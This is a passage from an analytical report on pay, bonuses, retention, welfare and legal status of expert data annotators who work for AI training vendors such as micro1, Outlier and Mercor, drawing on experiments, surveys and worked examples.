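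In a hypothetical group of 1,000 experts who leave at 10% a month, 729 remain after three months. If a bonus for staying halves the leaving rate, 857 remain, a gain of 128. But if 20% of them leave in the month after the vendor pays the bonus, 686 remain after four months, only 30 more than the 656 who would have remained without it. A vendor that stopped counting when it paid the bonus would overestimate its lasting effect.

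### What each bonus rewards

| Bonus for | What earns it | Likely effect when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Signing up and passing the tests | People stay only if the other terms are good |
| A busy period | Working on certain days | People return to their usual hours, or wait for the next bonus |
| A number of tasks | Reaching a total | Some people stop at the total |
| Quality | Scoring above a set level | Some people take less care |
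| Staying | Still being active on a set date | Departures that the bonus delayed come together |

A job advert for generalists, *Content Reviewer*, offers $150 to people who pass an exam, verify their identity and return their paperwork within seven days, and who then stay active. Because of the deadline, the bonus mainly rewards speed. For someone on $15 an hour, $150 is ten hours' pay, so it also makes up for tests and forms that would otherwise be unpaid work.

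Outlier compares its Missions bonus to taxi apps' surge pricing. Outlier's *Get paid to write the operations problems AI still can't solve* reports an average gain of 7.5% of earnings, and 11% for the top quarter of contributors. At a rate of $90 an hour, 7.5% is $6.75 an hour. But experts can't count on that money for long-term commitments such as a lease, and Outlier can stop offering Missions without announcing a pay cut.

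Frequent bonuses of this kind can also teach people to delay work until the next bonus. An engineer who could do ten hours of work this week at $90 an hour or next week at $105 an hour would earn $150 more by waiting. The vendor would then get less work done in ordinary weeks, which might lead it to offer another bonus.

### micro1's rest credits

micro1 introduced a quarterly bonus called "rest credits" on 1 October 2026. To qualify, an expert must earn pay in at least four two-week cycles during the quarter. A quarter has six or seven cycles, so she can take a month off and still qualify, which may explain the name. She then receives about 1% of her earnings, with a minimum of $75 and no maximum. She doesn't have to apply. The first quarter runs until the end of December, so nobody can yet say whether the bonus makes people stay.

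| Earnings in the quarter | Bonus | Share of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $75 | 7.5% |
| $3,000 | $75 | 2.5% |
| $7,500 | $75 | 1% |
| $11,700 | $117 | 1% |
| $46,800 | $468 | 1% |

An expert who works ten hours a week at $90 an hour earns $11,700 in a quarter. Her $117 bonus adds 90 cents an hour, so a rival offering $91 would still pay more. She would probably not leave for such a small difference, because joining the rival would mean more unpaid tests and training. The bonus could change her decision only if she were already close to undecided.

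Figures from Mercor suggest that many people would get just the minimum on these terms. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reports that Mercor pays over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That is roughly $470 a week each, or about $6,100 a quarter, 1% of which is $61. The average includes generalists, so micro1's experts may earn more.

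The bonus matters much more to someone close to qualifying. An expert who has earned pay in three cycles, and could do one hour of work at $90 in a fourth, would get at least $165 for that hour with the bonus. But micro1's published terms set no minimum work per cycle, so she could stop after the hour, and the number of active experts would rise with hardly any more work done. That might still help micro1 a little, since someone who logs in every few weeks is more likely to see the next invitation.

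An expert whose project pauses for two months may miss the bonus even though she was waiting for work the whole time. She is also among the most likely to leave. A small payment for staying available would reach her, while the rest credit goes mostly to people with steady projects, many of whom would have stayed without it.

micro1 also offers emergency grants for events such as a medical bill or a natural disaster. Former experts can apply too, so nobody has to stay to remain eligible. The grants may still affect what experts think of the company and whether they come back.

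### Milestones and extra pay at the start

The clearest experiment on bonuses and retention was run with generalists on Mechanical Turk. In *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014) gave people long batches of similar tasks and varied how they spread the same bonus money over each batch. Depending on the batch, people matched different names for the same product, sorted photographs of butterflies by species, or looked up companies' customer-service numbers. Each batch had fifty participants, who could stop whenever they liked.

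If 50 cents of bonus money is spread evenly over 50 tasks, each task pays one cent extra. A milestone scheme might instead pay nothing extra for nine tasks and ten cents extra for the tenth. The researchers also tried a bonus that started at about two cents per task and fell steadily to zero, and one that rose steadily from zero to about two cents.

In all three kinds of task, milestones kept the most people working to the end and the even scheme did badly. The falling scheme did better than the even and rising ones in the butterfly task, where people had to read about the species before they could work quickly. Difallah and colleagues think the high early pay made that effort feel worthwhile. A lawyer who has to learn a client's instructions is in a similar position, and a vendor could make her effort feel worthwhile by paying for her training.

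In a second experiment, people corrected up to ten essays in a batch. One batch paid 20 cents an essay plus milestone bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 cents after the third, sixth and tenth. A second paid 20 cents with no bonus. A third paid a flat 34 cents, which would cost the same as the milestone batch if everyone in it earned every bonus. Difallah and colleagues repeated this five times. The milestone batches needed fewer people than the plain 20-cent ones and finished 33% sooner on average. The 34-cent batches finished sooner still, because the higher rate attracted more people.

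The milestone scheme paid out only $2.44 of the $4.20 available for bonuses, so its total cost was $8.44, compared with $10.20 for the higher flat rate. It was cheaper because some people stopped before the next milestone. Anyone who corrected five essays got the first bonus but no bonus for the last two essays.

That saving would be harder to defend on an expert project. If a vendor promises $500 for completing 100 hours and the client cancels after 95, the expert loses the whole bonus. She may then ignore the next milestone. The vendor could avoid this by paying her a prorated $475 when it or the client ends the work early, and withholding the money only if she quits.

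People chose between the milestone and plain essay batches, so those willing to correct many essays may have picked the milestones. The tasks also took minutes at most, and nobody could continue past the end of a batch. The experiments can't show whether milestones bring people back for the next project.

### Bonuses for good work

Outlier advertises "quality-based rewards, paid weekly". Ho, Suri and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that whether such a reward improves the data depends on the task. They paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 deliberate spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other people found. Others got the extra dollar however well they did, and the rest got no bonus.

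People with the quality bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus, and so did people in the group where everyone received the extra dollar. The quality bonus was cheaper, at an average total of 97 cents a person compared with $1.50, but workers in that group therefore took home about a third less. The researchers didn't test which group would come back for more work.

Extra pay without conditions had not improved quality in most earlier experiments on the site. Ho and colleagues suggest that people tried harder when the pay was higher because they had more to lose and were unsure how many mistakes they had to find to avoid rejection. When the researchers told people that finding one mistake was enough to get paid, those without a bonus found 1.5 fewer.

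The size and conditions of the bonus mattered too. An extra five cents, or 10% of the basic pay, had little or no effect. Requiring people to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes worked about equally well, but requiring them to find every mistake brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. The one-dollar bonus that worked was twice the basic pay. For an expert on $90 an hour, the equivalent would be an extra $180 an hour, far more than Outlier's average of 7.5% from Missions.

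Bonuses did not improve transcription of heavily accented speech. Average accuracy was only 75%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but people who spent longer did no better. In proofreading, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at fixed pay before offering a quality bonus, to check whether people who spend more time do better work.

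Rubric writing would probably pass that test in part. A lawyer who spends another half hour on a rubric may notice a missing criterion, but a bonus won't help if she doesn't know the area of law. She would also need to trust the grading. Careful experts often disagree, so a bonus based on one reviewer's score would depend partly on luck. A vendor could reduce the luck by averaging several reviewers' scores over a month.

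### An unexpected raise

How a vendor presents extra money can matter as much as the amount. For *When 3+1 > 4* (2016), Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra hired 266 data-entry workers on oDesk for a single four-hour job typing out distorted words from images. They offered one group $3 an hour and another $4. A third group accepted the job at $3, then learned before starting that the budget was larger than expected and they would get $4.

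The people hired at $4 typed no more words than those hired at $3. Those who got the surprise raise typed about 20% more than either group, and they stayed ahead for all four hours, which some people spread over a week.

| Offer | Correct words in four hours | Pay | Pay per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour | About 730 | $12 | 1.6 cents |
| $4 an hour | About 730 | $16 | 2.2 cents |
| $3, then a surprise raise to $4 | About 876 | $16 | 1.8 cents |

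An extra dollar raised output more when it came as a surprise than when it was part of the starting rate, but paying $3 with no extra dollar still cost the least per word. The exception was workers who had previously earned the least, whose output rose by 54% for 33% more pay. Gilchrist and colleagues caution that these groups were small.

Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect but didn't find it. They had people on Mechanical Turk spot differences between pairs of pictures, a task that took about nine minutes. People who expected $1.50 did as well as those who expected 50 cents and then got a surprise dollar. A longer job may give people more chance to return a favour, or the effect may be less general than the oDesk result suggests.

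Neither experiment measured retention, and both hid the extra money from the surprised group until they had accepted the job. An engineer choosing between vendors would see only the lower rate, so a vendor that kept its raises secret would lose applicants. Surprises would also stop working after two or three, because people would expect the next one and be disappointed without it. Ending the raise later would look like a pay cut.

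### An attendance bonus that backfired

A bonus can also change what people think an employer expects of them. *When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) tested an attendance bonus on 346 apprentices in a German supermarket chain throughout 2018. One group earned €60 in shopping credit for every three months without an unplanned absence, up to €240. Another earned an extra day's holiday instead, and a third had no bonus.

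The apprentices who could earn the money bonus were absent about 50% more than they would otherwise have been, or more than five extra days a year each. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The increase occurred only among new apprentices, not those in their second year, and the new apprentices' absence stayed high even after the bonus ended. The holiday bonus had no clear effect.

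In a survey that about a third of the apprentices answered, those offered money felt less guilty about missing work when they weren't ill, and less bound by their contract to turn up. Alfitian and colleagues conclude that the bonus had made attendance seem optional. New apprentices, who were still learning what was normal, were the most likely to see it that way. One benefit was that only 54% of the apprentices offered money fully agreed that they sometimes came to work ill, compared with 74% of those without a bonus.

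Expert annotators have no duty to work every day and aren't paid for days they don't work, whereas the apprentices could claim sick pay. Guilt about absence therefore motivates the annotators much less. But new experts also learn what is normal from a vendor's rules. If micro1's newcomers come to see four cycles a quarter as the expected amount, some who would have worked in all six may do less. micro1 could check for this by counting how many people stop after the fourth cycle.

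### Whether money displaces other motives

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against relying on incentives. They hold that payment gradually replaces people's own reasons for doing a task well. Data collectors then have to pay more and control the work more tightly, and people respond with shortcuts such as having an AI do the task. Santy and colleagues propose designing work that people want to do, for example as games, and using money sparingly.

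Santy and colleagues present no new data. They base much of their argument on a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward for drawing later drew less in their free time than the others. Those who got a surprise reward didn't lose interest. Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia, whose editors produce good work without pay.

The experiments with paid adults only partly support this argument. Ho and colleagues' quality bonus improved proofreading, which is evidence against the idea that incentives generally spoil people's work. The German bonus did lasting damage, but the apprentices' answers suggested a weaker sense of duty, with no sign that they had become less attached to their employer.

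The children in the drawing experiment also didn't need the reward to live on. A laid-off writer who rates chatbots to pay her bills may enjoy the work, as Katya did, but she wouldn't do 20 hours of it a week for free. The harm in the experiment appeared once the reward had stopped, so the experiment is a better argument against temporary bonuses than against a high regular rate.

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compared paid and unpaid contributors to the same public online spreadsheet of computer science professors. The unpaid contributors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate as the paid contributors' for facts that were hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate for facts that required expertise. But the unpaid contributors also knew more about computer science and were more interested in it. This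 selection effect could explain the difference even if pay reduced no one's motivation, so the result does not clearly support Santy and colleagues.

Wallace and colleagues also had 121 of these people make 20 choices, each between two imaginary tasks. The tasks differed in eight ways, including hourly pay, length, difficulty and whether they looked interesting. For paid workers, pay influenced these choices 70% more than their impression of the task, such as whether it was interesting, ethical or helpful to others. For unpaid contributors, pay had 40% less influence than their impression of the task.

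In both groups, people whose edits had all been correct cared less about pay than the others did, though everyone still preferred the highest rate on offer, $16 an hour. This suggests a vendor might attract careful people by offering interesting work and explaining its purpose, though not as a substitute for fair pay. Wallace and colleagues asked about imaginary tasks and never withdrew a payment, so their results can't show whether a bonus reduces interest once it ends. A vendor could find out by offering a one-month bonus to a random half of its experts, then comparing the two halves' work over the following three months.

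### What each change has to achieve

The figures in this comparison are invented. A vendor has 1,000 experts who each work 40 hours a month at $90 an hour, so it pays them $3.6 million a month. Each month 10% of them leave, and replacing each one costs $1,500, or $150,000 a month in total. A change pays for itself through retention alone if it cuts replacement costs by at least as much as it raises other costs.

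| Change | Monthly cost | Departures it must prevent, out of 100 | Leaving rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4% raise | $144,000 | 96 | 0.4% |
| A 1% bonus that everyone receives | $36,000 | 24 | 7.6% |
| A member of staff who forecasts work and explains decisions | $12,000 | 8 | 9.2% |
| Payment two weeks sooner | $11,000 | 7.4 | 9.3% |

Earlier payment is cheap because the vendor pays the same wages either way. It only has to borrow $3.6 million for an extra 14 days, which costs about $11,000 at 8% a year, or $11 for each expert. By the same calculation, the earlier payment is worth about $41 a month to an expert who borrows at 30%, but only $7 to one whose savings earn 5%.

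The raise is very unlikely to pay for itself through retention. The vendor spends 24 times as much on pay as on replacements, so a 1% raise would have to cut departures by 24% to break even. In the warehouses that Emanuel and Harrington studied, a 1% raise cut departures by about 8.7%. At that rate, a 4% raise would prevent about 35 departures and save $52,000, leaving $92,000 of its cost uncovered.

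As in the earlier example of a 5% raise, the calculation is more favorable for experts who work few hours. The vendor could also limit the raise to specialists who cost far more than $1,500 to replace, but this might annoy colleagues who find out.

Better data could make the raise worthwhile. If the client values the data from each hour of work at $150, the month's data is worth $6 million. The uncovered $92,000 is about 1.5% of that, so the raise would break even if it made the data about 1.5% more valuable. That seems possible, since the warehouse workers became more productive after their raise.

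The vendor doesn't necessarily receive that extra value. If the client pays a fixed price per hour, the vendor bears the cost of the raise and the client gets the better data. The vendor then has good reason to choose cheap bonuses, even when a raise would benefit the two companies overall. A client that wants experienced people on its project may therefore have to agree on a minimum rate for them in its contract with the vendor, and pay for it.

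### When a bonus is the better choice

A bonus makes most sense when the vendor's need is also temporary. In another invented example, a client needs 40 experts for four more weeks. Four would normally leave in that time, and each departure would cost $8,000 by delaying the dataset. A $400 bonus for staying to the end would cost at most $16,000, so it would pay for itself if it kept two of those four. The vendor loses nothing if the experts leave after the four weeks, because it no longer needs them. Paying the same people an extra $400 every month for a year would cost $192,000.

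A bonus also suits a vendor that can't promise the money for long. If one client pays extra for urgent work, the vendor can add $10 an hour and say from the start that the bonus will end in three weeks, so experts can plan for it. If the vendor called it a raise and later withdrew it, some experts would probably quit.

A bonus is a poor remedy for problems that return every week. A $117 payment in January won't help an expert who waits for tasks every evening in November, or one who can't find out why a reviewer rejected her work. The vendor would have to keep paying bonuses for as long as the problem lasted. If 24 of the 100 people who leave each month do so because nobody tells them when work will resume, an accurate forecast might keep most of those 24 at a third of the cost of the 1% bonus.

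## What surveys and interviews show about annotators' welfare

An expert who waits for tasks every evening may still be working for the same vendor a year later, and the vendor will count her as retained. Retention figures don't show whether she is doing well or has no better option. Surveys and interviews can help to answer that, although most published so far cover generalists or mixed groups.

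### Two American surveys from 2025

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. In October 2025, Oxford Economics surveyed 914 American annotators on Outlier for the platform's owner, Scale AI. The two studies produced very different results.

| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Oxford Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A technology workers' union and an advocacy group | Scale AI |
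| Money | 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities | 94% came for extra income |
| Time | 66% waited at least three hours a week for tasks | 93% came because they could set their own hours |
| Future | 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs | 75% hoped to use their skills later in AI or technology |

The median respondent to the union's survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if the work continued all year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food assistance and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. On Outlier, 84% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and 41% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, compared with 17% of all American workers.

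Part of the contrast comes from differences between the respondents. The union's interviewees included Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, and many American data workers like him are employed by contractors. The work was probably the main source of income for many of them, at 29 paid hours a week. More than half of the Outlier annotators spent under 20 hours a week on annotation, and 23% had a full-time job elsewhere, with a salary that would make a week without tasks much less harmful.

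The two surveys also covered different topics. A single mother could truthfully tell Scale AI that flexible hours drew her to the work and that she spends the money on rent, and tell the union that she worries about the rent. Some of the less prominent results from Outlier do suggest financial pressure. 87% of its annotators used the income for living costs, and 31% used it for health or medical expenses. If the work disappeared, 39% would cut their personal spending, 16% would run down their savings and 13% would borrow.

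The sponsors of both surveys had an interest in the results. Oxford Economics wrote its questions in consultation with Scale AI, many of which asked people to agree or disagree with favourable statements about the work. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so this format probably made the answers more positive. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want new protections for data workers, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey. The small sample matters less, because if the 160 people had been randomly selected, the 86% figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

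Both surveys include annotators who are not experts. On Outlier, 21% of respondents worked mostly on language, 18% on creative writing and 13% on generalist projects, compared with 6% on biology and 5% on mathematics. Only 39% listed subject expertise among the most important skills for the job. The 94% who reported other activities include stay-at-home parents, retired people and freelancers looking for a job. About 57% had a job or business or were in college.

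### Why current annotators can't explain departures

Oxford Economics e-mailed a random selection of Outlier's American annotators, which is better than asking for volunteers on a forum. But the invitation was unlikely to reach people who had closed their accounts, or who had lost them as circe's friend R did. Oxford Economics also didn't report a response rate, so it's hard to tell whether contented annotators were more likely to answer.

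Surveys of current annotators can make a vendor look much better than it is, because people who dislike the work are more likely to leave. Suppose 1,000 people join, and 300 of them dislike the work. Within three months, 80% of those 300 leave, along with 20% of the other 700. That leaves 60 people who dislike the work and 560 who don't. A survey of everyone remaining would show that about 90% are content, compared with 70% of everyone who joined. It would also leave out the people who could explain why they left.

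The same survey might mislead a vendor about the effect of its own efforts. If a bonus persuades 90 more of the unhappy annotators to stay, retention rises from 62% to 71%, but the share of remaining annotators who are content falls from 90% to 79%. A vendor that looked only at satisfaction would conclude that the bonus had made people less content. To avoid this, it could contact everyone who joined in a given month, six months after they joined, and ask those who left where they went and why.

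### Ratings and surveys outside the United States

Fairwork (2025) rated 16 platforms for remote work on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, giving up to two points for each. It gives a point only when it finds clear evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a zero can mean that conditions are bad or that the company didn't cooperate. The 16 include Remotasks, another of Scale AI's platforms, but not Mercor, Surge AI, micro1 or Handshake.

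| Platform | Score out of 10 | Evidence of pay for all completed work | Evidence of health and safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Appen | 3 | No | Yes |
| Remotasks | 2 | No | Yes |
| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mechanical Turk | 0 | No | No |

Translated, whose annotators NVIDIA used for its public dataset, shared the top score with two other companies. Its translators are closer to expert annotators than most workers in the ratings are. Prolific got every point for conditions and contracts but none for management or representation. Prolific also says many of its participants have stayed for years, so people evidently stay on a platform that Fairwork finds meets only half of its standards.

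Scores partly reflect written policy. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from one point to eight after it made 14 changes to its terms of service. A new rule that lets workers redo a rejected job helps anyone who needs it, but it may take months to affect how most people feel about the platform.

Fairwork also surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Startups Magazine's *Oxford report reveals gig economy’s failure to meet basic labour standards* reports that 31% had gone unpaid for some work and 38% had been paid late. Fairwork took up to 70 people from each global platform regardless of its size, so these figures don't describe a typical remote worker. The survey also excluded anyone with less than a month's experience, and therefore most of the people who quit early.

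Fairwork (2025) gave a score of four out of ten to a centre in the Philippines where Appen employed about 1,400 data workers. The centre paid about $278 a month, more than the local minimum wage, but Fairwork found too little evidence that this was enough to live on. Although these workers had steady jobs with monthly wages, 57% of the 129 who answered Fairwork's survey worried most of the time or always about covering their living costs, and only 5% never did.

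Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, found through online groups and participants' acquaintances. Mushro is also affiliated with the vendor Sapien AI. Half of the annotators said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The survey reports that 71.4% had two or more jobs, but some annotators must have skipped that question, since 71.4% of 30 is not a whole number. Women named low pay and missing benefits as their main difficulties, followed by scarce work, managing their time, anxiety and long hours of sitting.

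Mushro also describes María, a mother of two in Caracas who starts looking for Remotasks projects at four in the morning. If she logs in 15 minutes late, all the tasks may be gone, so she has little of the flexibility that attracted 93% of the Outlier annotators.

In Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in six countries have studied their own workplaces together with colleagues. Workers may tell a colleague things they would hide from a vendor's survey, but this method is better for discovering problems than for estimating how common they are. Most of the participants are not experts.

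### Evidence on experts

Nobody seems to have published a large independent survey of expert annotators' welfare. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) is the closest in size and uses micro1's records on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. In all four fields, they earned more per hour from annotation than they reported earning in their main job. The gains were uneven even within a field, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.38, where 0 means everyone gains equally.

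That result is better evidence about hourly rates than about living standards. A surgeon who earns more in the operating theatre than micro1 offers has little reason to join, so the people in the data are mostly those for whom annotation pays well. Living standards also depend on hours. An engineer who earns $50 an hour for 40 hours in her main job and $80 an hour for five hours of annotation makes $2,400 a week. If she loses the main job, her average hourly pay rises, but her weekly income falls to $400.

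A 2026 study interviewed academics and professionals who did this work, often for more than $75 an hour. It calls their output "premium labels" because companies use the experts' degrees, knowledge and prestige to sell it at a higher price. Some interviewees described the work as consulting, service to their field or moonlighting, while others called it exploitation. Some feared that it would undermine their profession, and others hoped to influence AI from the inside. The pay, the prestige and the chance to see AI development from the inside attracted critics as well as supporters, so a vendor can't assume that the experts who stay approve of the work.

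One small survey suggests that annotators can enjoy a well-run project. All 11 respondents to a voluntary survey in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI models that grade other models, said they enjoyed the task and were glad they had done it. Eight thought the pay was fair, and none thought it was unfair. Six found the task repetitive but still enjoyed it. The survey covered only 11 people on one research project, so its results can't represent the industry.

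### Stress and isolation

The best evidence of stress comes from the Philippine centre, where workers had daily targets for speed and accuracy. One in five survey respondents struggled to meet them, and supervisors reprimanded them when they failed. Workers reported headaches, tired eyes, blurred vision and back pain. Those who checked violent or obscene material said it came back to them off duty and in dreams. One said graphic content had become normal to them.

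Experts on rubric projects see less of this material, though some will encounter it in their own field. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns to write autopsy reports from thousands of items that people have sorted and annotated. A pathologist has training and colleagues to help with such images, which a generalist on the same project might lack.

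Most experts are more likely to be stressed by irregular work and tight targets, like those that Mimi and the retail expert faced. Tight targets are also common among lower-paid workers. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an average time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Isolation has attracted less research. Remote annotators may never meet a colleague, and confidentiality rules limit what they can tell friends about their work. An annotator in Venezuela told Mushro that few people there knew what the work was. Isolation probably doesn't much bother a hospital doctor who annotates on Sundays, but it could be harder on a writer who has lost an office job and now annotates alone all week.

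### Training a replacement

Katya had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT, and according to 凤凰网, she was depressed by the idea of teaching a model to do that work, and to do it badly. She still enjoyed the tasks, and she stopped only because the project soon ended.

In the union's survey, 52% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. Respondents also worried about AI more widely, with 74% concerned about disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. Experts might answer the questions about jobs differently. For a search rater, "my own job" probably means rating search results, but a lawyer who annotates in the evening could mean either annotation or law, so a survey of experts would have to ask about the two separately.

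*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) traces translators' anxiety to the fact that they use AI, teach it, may be replaced by it and supply the good data it still needs. The essay argues that other specialists will end up in the same position, including lawyers who review contracts and doctors who make diagnoses. Experts' judgement is valuable to developers because models lack it, so each good rubric an expert sells may reduce what the next one is worth.

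The work leaves some experts less worried. Futurism reports that Sara Kubik, a lawyer who supplements her income through Mercor, said it had taught her "the limitations of AI". She may be right about the models she saw, but annotators often have to look for questions that a model gets wrong, so they see unusually many failures. The linguist who ran out of questions that his model couldn't answer drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of work.

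Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied the vendors' public statements. According to Rutgers, Wolfe's university, they read posts by five data companies and their chief executives, then analysed 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. They sorted what they found by how the executives described the expertise of AI, people and institutions. They are concerned about what happens to careers if AI makes expert knowledge cheap. Dangol said the future these companies describe "looks precarious" and compared it to lower-paid gig work.

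Executives on podcasts are often speaking to investors and customers, who want to hear that AI will take over valuable work. Their statements don't show what will happen to lawyers or how annotators feel. But experts can hear them too, and if a vendor tells investors that its data will replace professionals while telling professionals that it offers them a career, some may believe what it tells investors.

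### Staying and faring well

People can stay in bad work and leave good work, so retention and welfare need separate measures.

| | Faring well | Faring badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | A doctor who enjoys the projects and doesn't need the money | A Musen contractor who can't afford to refuse a lower rate |
| Leaves | A graduate who uses the experience to get a permanent job | A mathematician who loses his account without an explanation |

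Even highly qualified people can stay in this work because they lack alternatives. Futurism reports that Jen, who had a PhD from an Ivy League university, had to move in with her sister and live on food stamps. She applied to Mercor out of desperation for a role at $55 an hour, far more than she earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. If she got the role, she would have good reason to stay through pauses and rejections that would drive a salaried philosopher away. According to Bianet, the people who now do this work include recent graduates with advanced degrees in a "brutal job market."

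In the model of quitting described earlier, an engineer who gets an outside offer every two months leaves at a rate of 15% a month. If a recession cuts this to one offer every ten months, and each offer still has a one-in-five chance of beating her current rate of pay, she leaves at a rate of 7% a month. Her expected stay rises from under seven months to over 14, although the vendor has done nothing to keep her. A change in a vendor's retention from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in the job market.

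Many annotators also hope to move on. When Oxford Economics asked where they saw themselves in five to ten years, 37% chose a full-time job in AI or a related field, 20% a job in another industry and 17% a business of their own. If annotation helps them reach these goals, leaving will be a good outcome for them. A vendor that kept in touch could still benefit, since former annotators might return for occasional projects or recommend the work to colleagues.

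A few questions could distinguish these cases. A vendor could ask current experts whether they would stay if offered the same pay elsewhere, and whether they would recommend the work to a friend who already had a job. It could ask those who left whether their new work was better. Answers to an outside researcher would be more believable, because experts who depend on the vendor for their next project have a reason to sound happy.

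### Working conditions and data quality

Poor conditions could harm the data as well as the workers who produce it. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. This probably made some of their work worse, but the survey recorded workers' opinions and didn't check their work for mistakes.

Some of the experiments described earlier support specific links, such as the one between seemingly pointless work and less accurate labels. But demanding work doesn't always produce bad data. In the four-week study of social influence, agreement among the experts rose slightly even though annotators found the work more demanding by the end.

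AI developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers, and usually treat disagreement as random error around one stable preference. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that strain might change what a rater prefers. For example, an exhausted rater might favour a reassuring answer over a more careful one.

If a share q of the choices come from strained raters, the training data contain this average preference for the careful answer:

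average = (1 − q) × p(rested) + q × p(strained)

Suppose raters are choosing between a careful answer and a reassuring one, and rested raters choose the careful answer 60% of the time while strained raters choose it 30% of the time. If strained raters make half of the choices, the average is 45%, and training will favour the reassuring answer. The same happens whenever strained raters make more than a third of the choices. If strain only made people guess, they would choose the careful answer half of the time, the average would be 55%, and training would still favour the careful answer. Collecting more data would correct for guesses but not for a shared change in preference.

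Vendors that check quality by comparing annotators' work could miss such a change, because annotators under the same pressure could all shift in the same direction.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results that confirm the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less of it from people who rank ordinary answers. They also don't claim that strained raters shaped any particular model. The 30% in my example is invented, and the true change could be zero.

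A vendor could test the idea fairly cheaply. It could give a random half of its experts generous time for each task and the other half the usual time target, at the same hourly pay, and have both groups rate some of the same pairs of answers. Those ratings would show whether time pressure changed the experts' preferences. Reviewers who didn't know which group an expert was in could grade the rubrics to see whether pressure made the work worse. The vendor would also have to count departures from each group, because if the most careful people left the hurried group, its average quality would fall even if pressure had no effect on those who stayed.

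### Support from vendors

Appen offers its Philippine employees more support than most freelancers get, including access to a nurse and a physiotherapist. In November 2024, the company started a programme for people who check harmful content. It includes counselling, changes of shift, temporary changes of duties, a compulsory mental health seminar and ten extra days of paid leave ("reset days"). A tool blurs disturbing images, but workers have to remove the blur when it stops them from judging an image correctly. Appen also stopped using software that monitored workers' screens.

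Fairwork credited Appen for these changes but gave it no point for safe working conditions, because the daily targets and the threat of dismissal remained. Counselling may help workers cope with targets that are too high, but lowering the targets would remove the cause. There are no results showing whether the programme has improved workers' health or led anyone to stay.

Seven of the 16 platforms in the other Fairwork assessment had measures to reduce health and safety risks, and more than half offered no wellbeing support, according to Startups Magazine. micro1 offers its experts a confidential hotline and emergency grants, and uses its happiness index to judge project leads. It hasn't published how many people use the hotline or get a grant.

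A hotline may do little for an expert whose main worry is next month's rent. Paid leave like Appen's reset days would help her more, because a freelancer can take a day off whenever she likes but loses that day's income.

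## Contractor status and legal protection

Appen can give its Philippine workers paid reset days because it employs them. Nearly all expert annotators are independent contractors, so they usually have no right to paid leave, minimum pay or overtime. Vendors write this status into their contracts, but a court can disregard the contract if a vendor treats annotators as employees in practice. Annotators have asked American courts to do that in suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. One suit has led to a large settlement, but no court appears to have decided whether annotators are employees.

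### California's test, applied to one engineer

All three companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of the ABC test. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, sets out the test.

An engineer in Oakland might have a full-time job and annotate for a vendor in the evenings. She would choose her hours, but the vendor would monitor her screen and give her detailed instructions.

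| What the vendor must prove | Helps the vendor | Hurts the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A. She is free from its control, on paper and in practice | She picks her hours and can decline projects | It sets her pay and target times, takes screenshots and can remove her |
| B. Her work is outside its usual business | It may call itself a marketplace that introduces experts to clients | It sells the data she produces |
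| C. She has an independent business doing the same kind of work | She also annotates for a rival vendor | She has no clients or prices of her own |

The vendor has to meet all three conditions, so her free choice of hours isn't enough by itself to make her a contractor. B is probably the hardest for the vendor to meet. A company that only introduced experts to clients might have an argument, but this one also checks the work, pays for it and sells the result. Her full-time job doesn't help the vendor much with C, because being someone else's employee is different from running a business. She would probably count as an employee.

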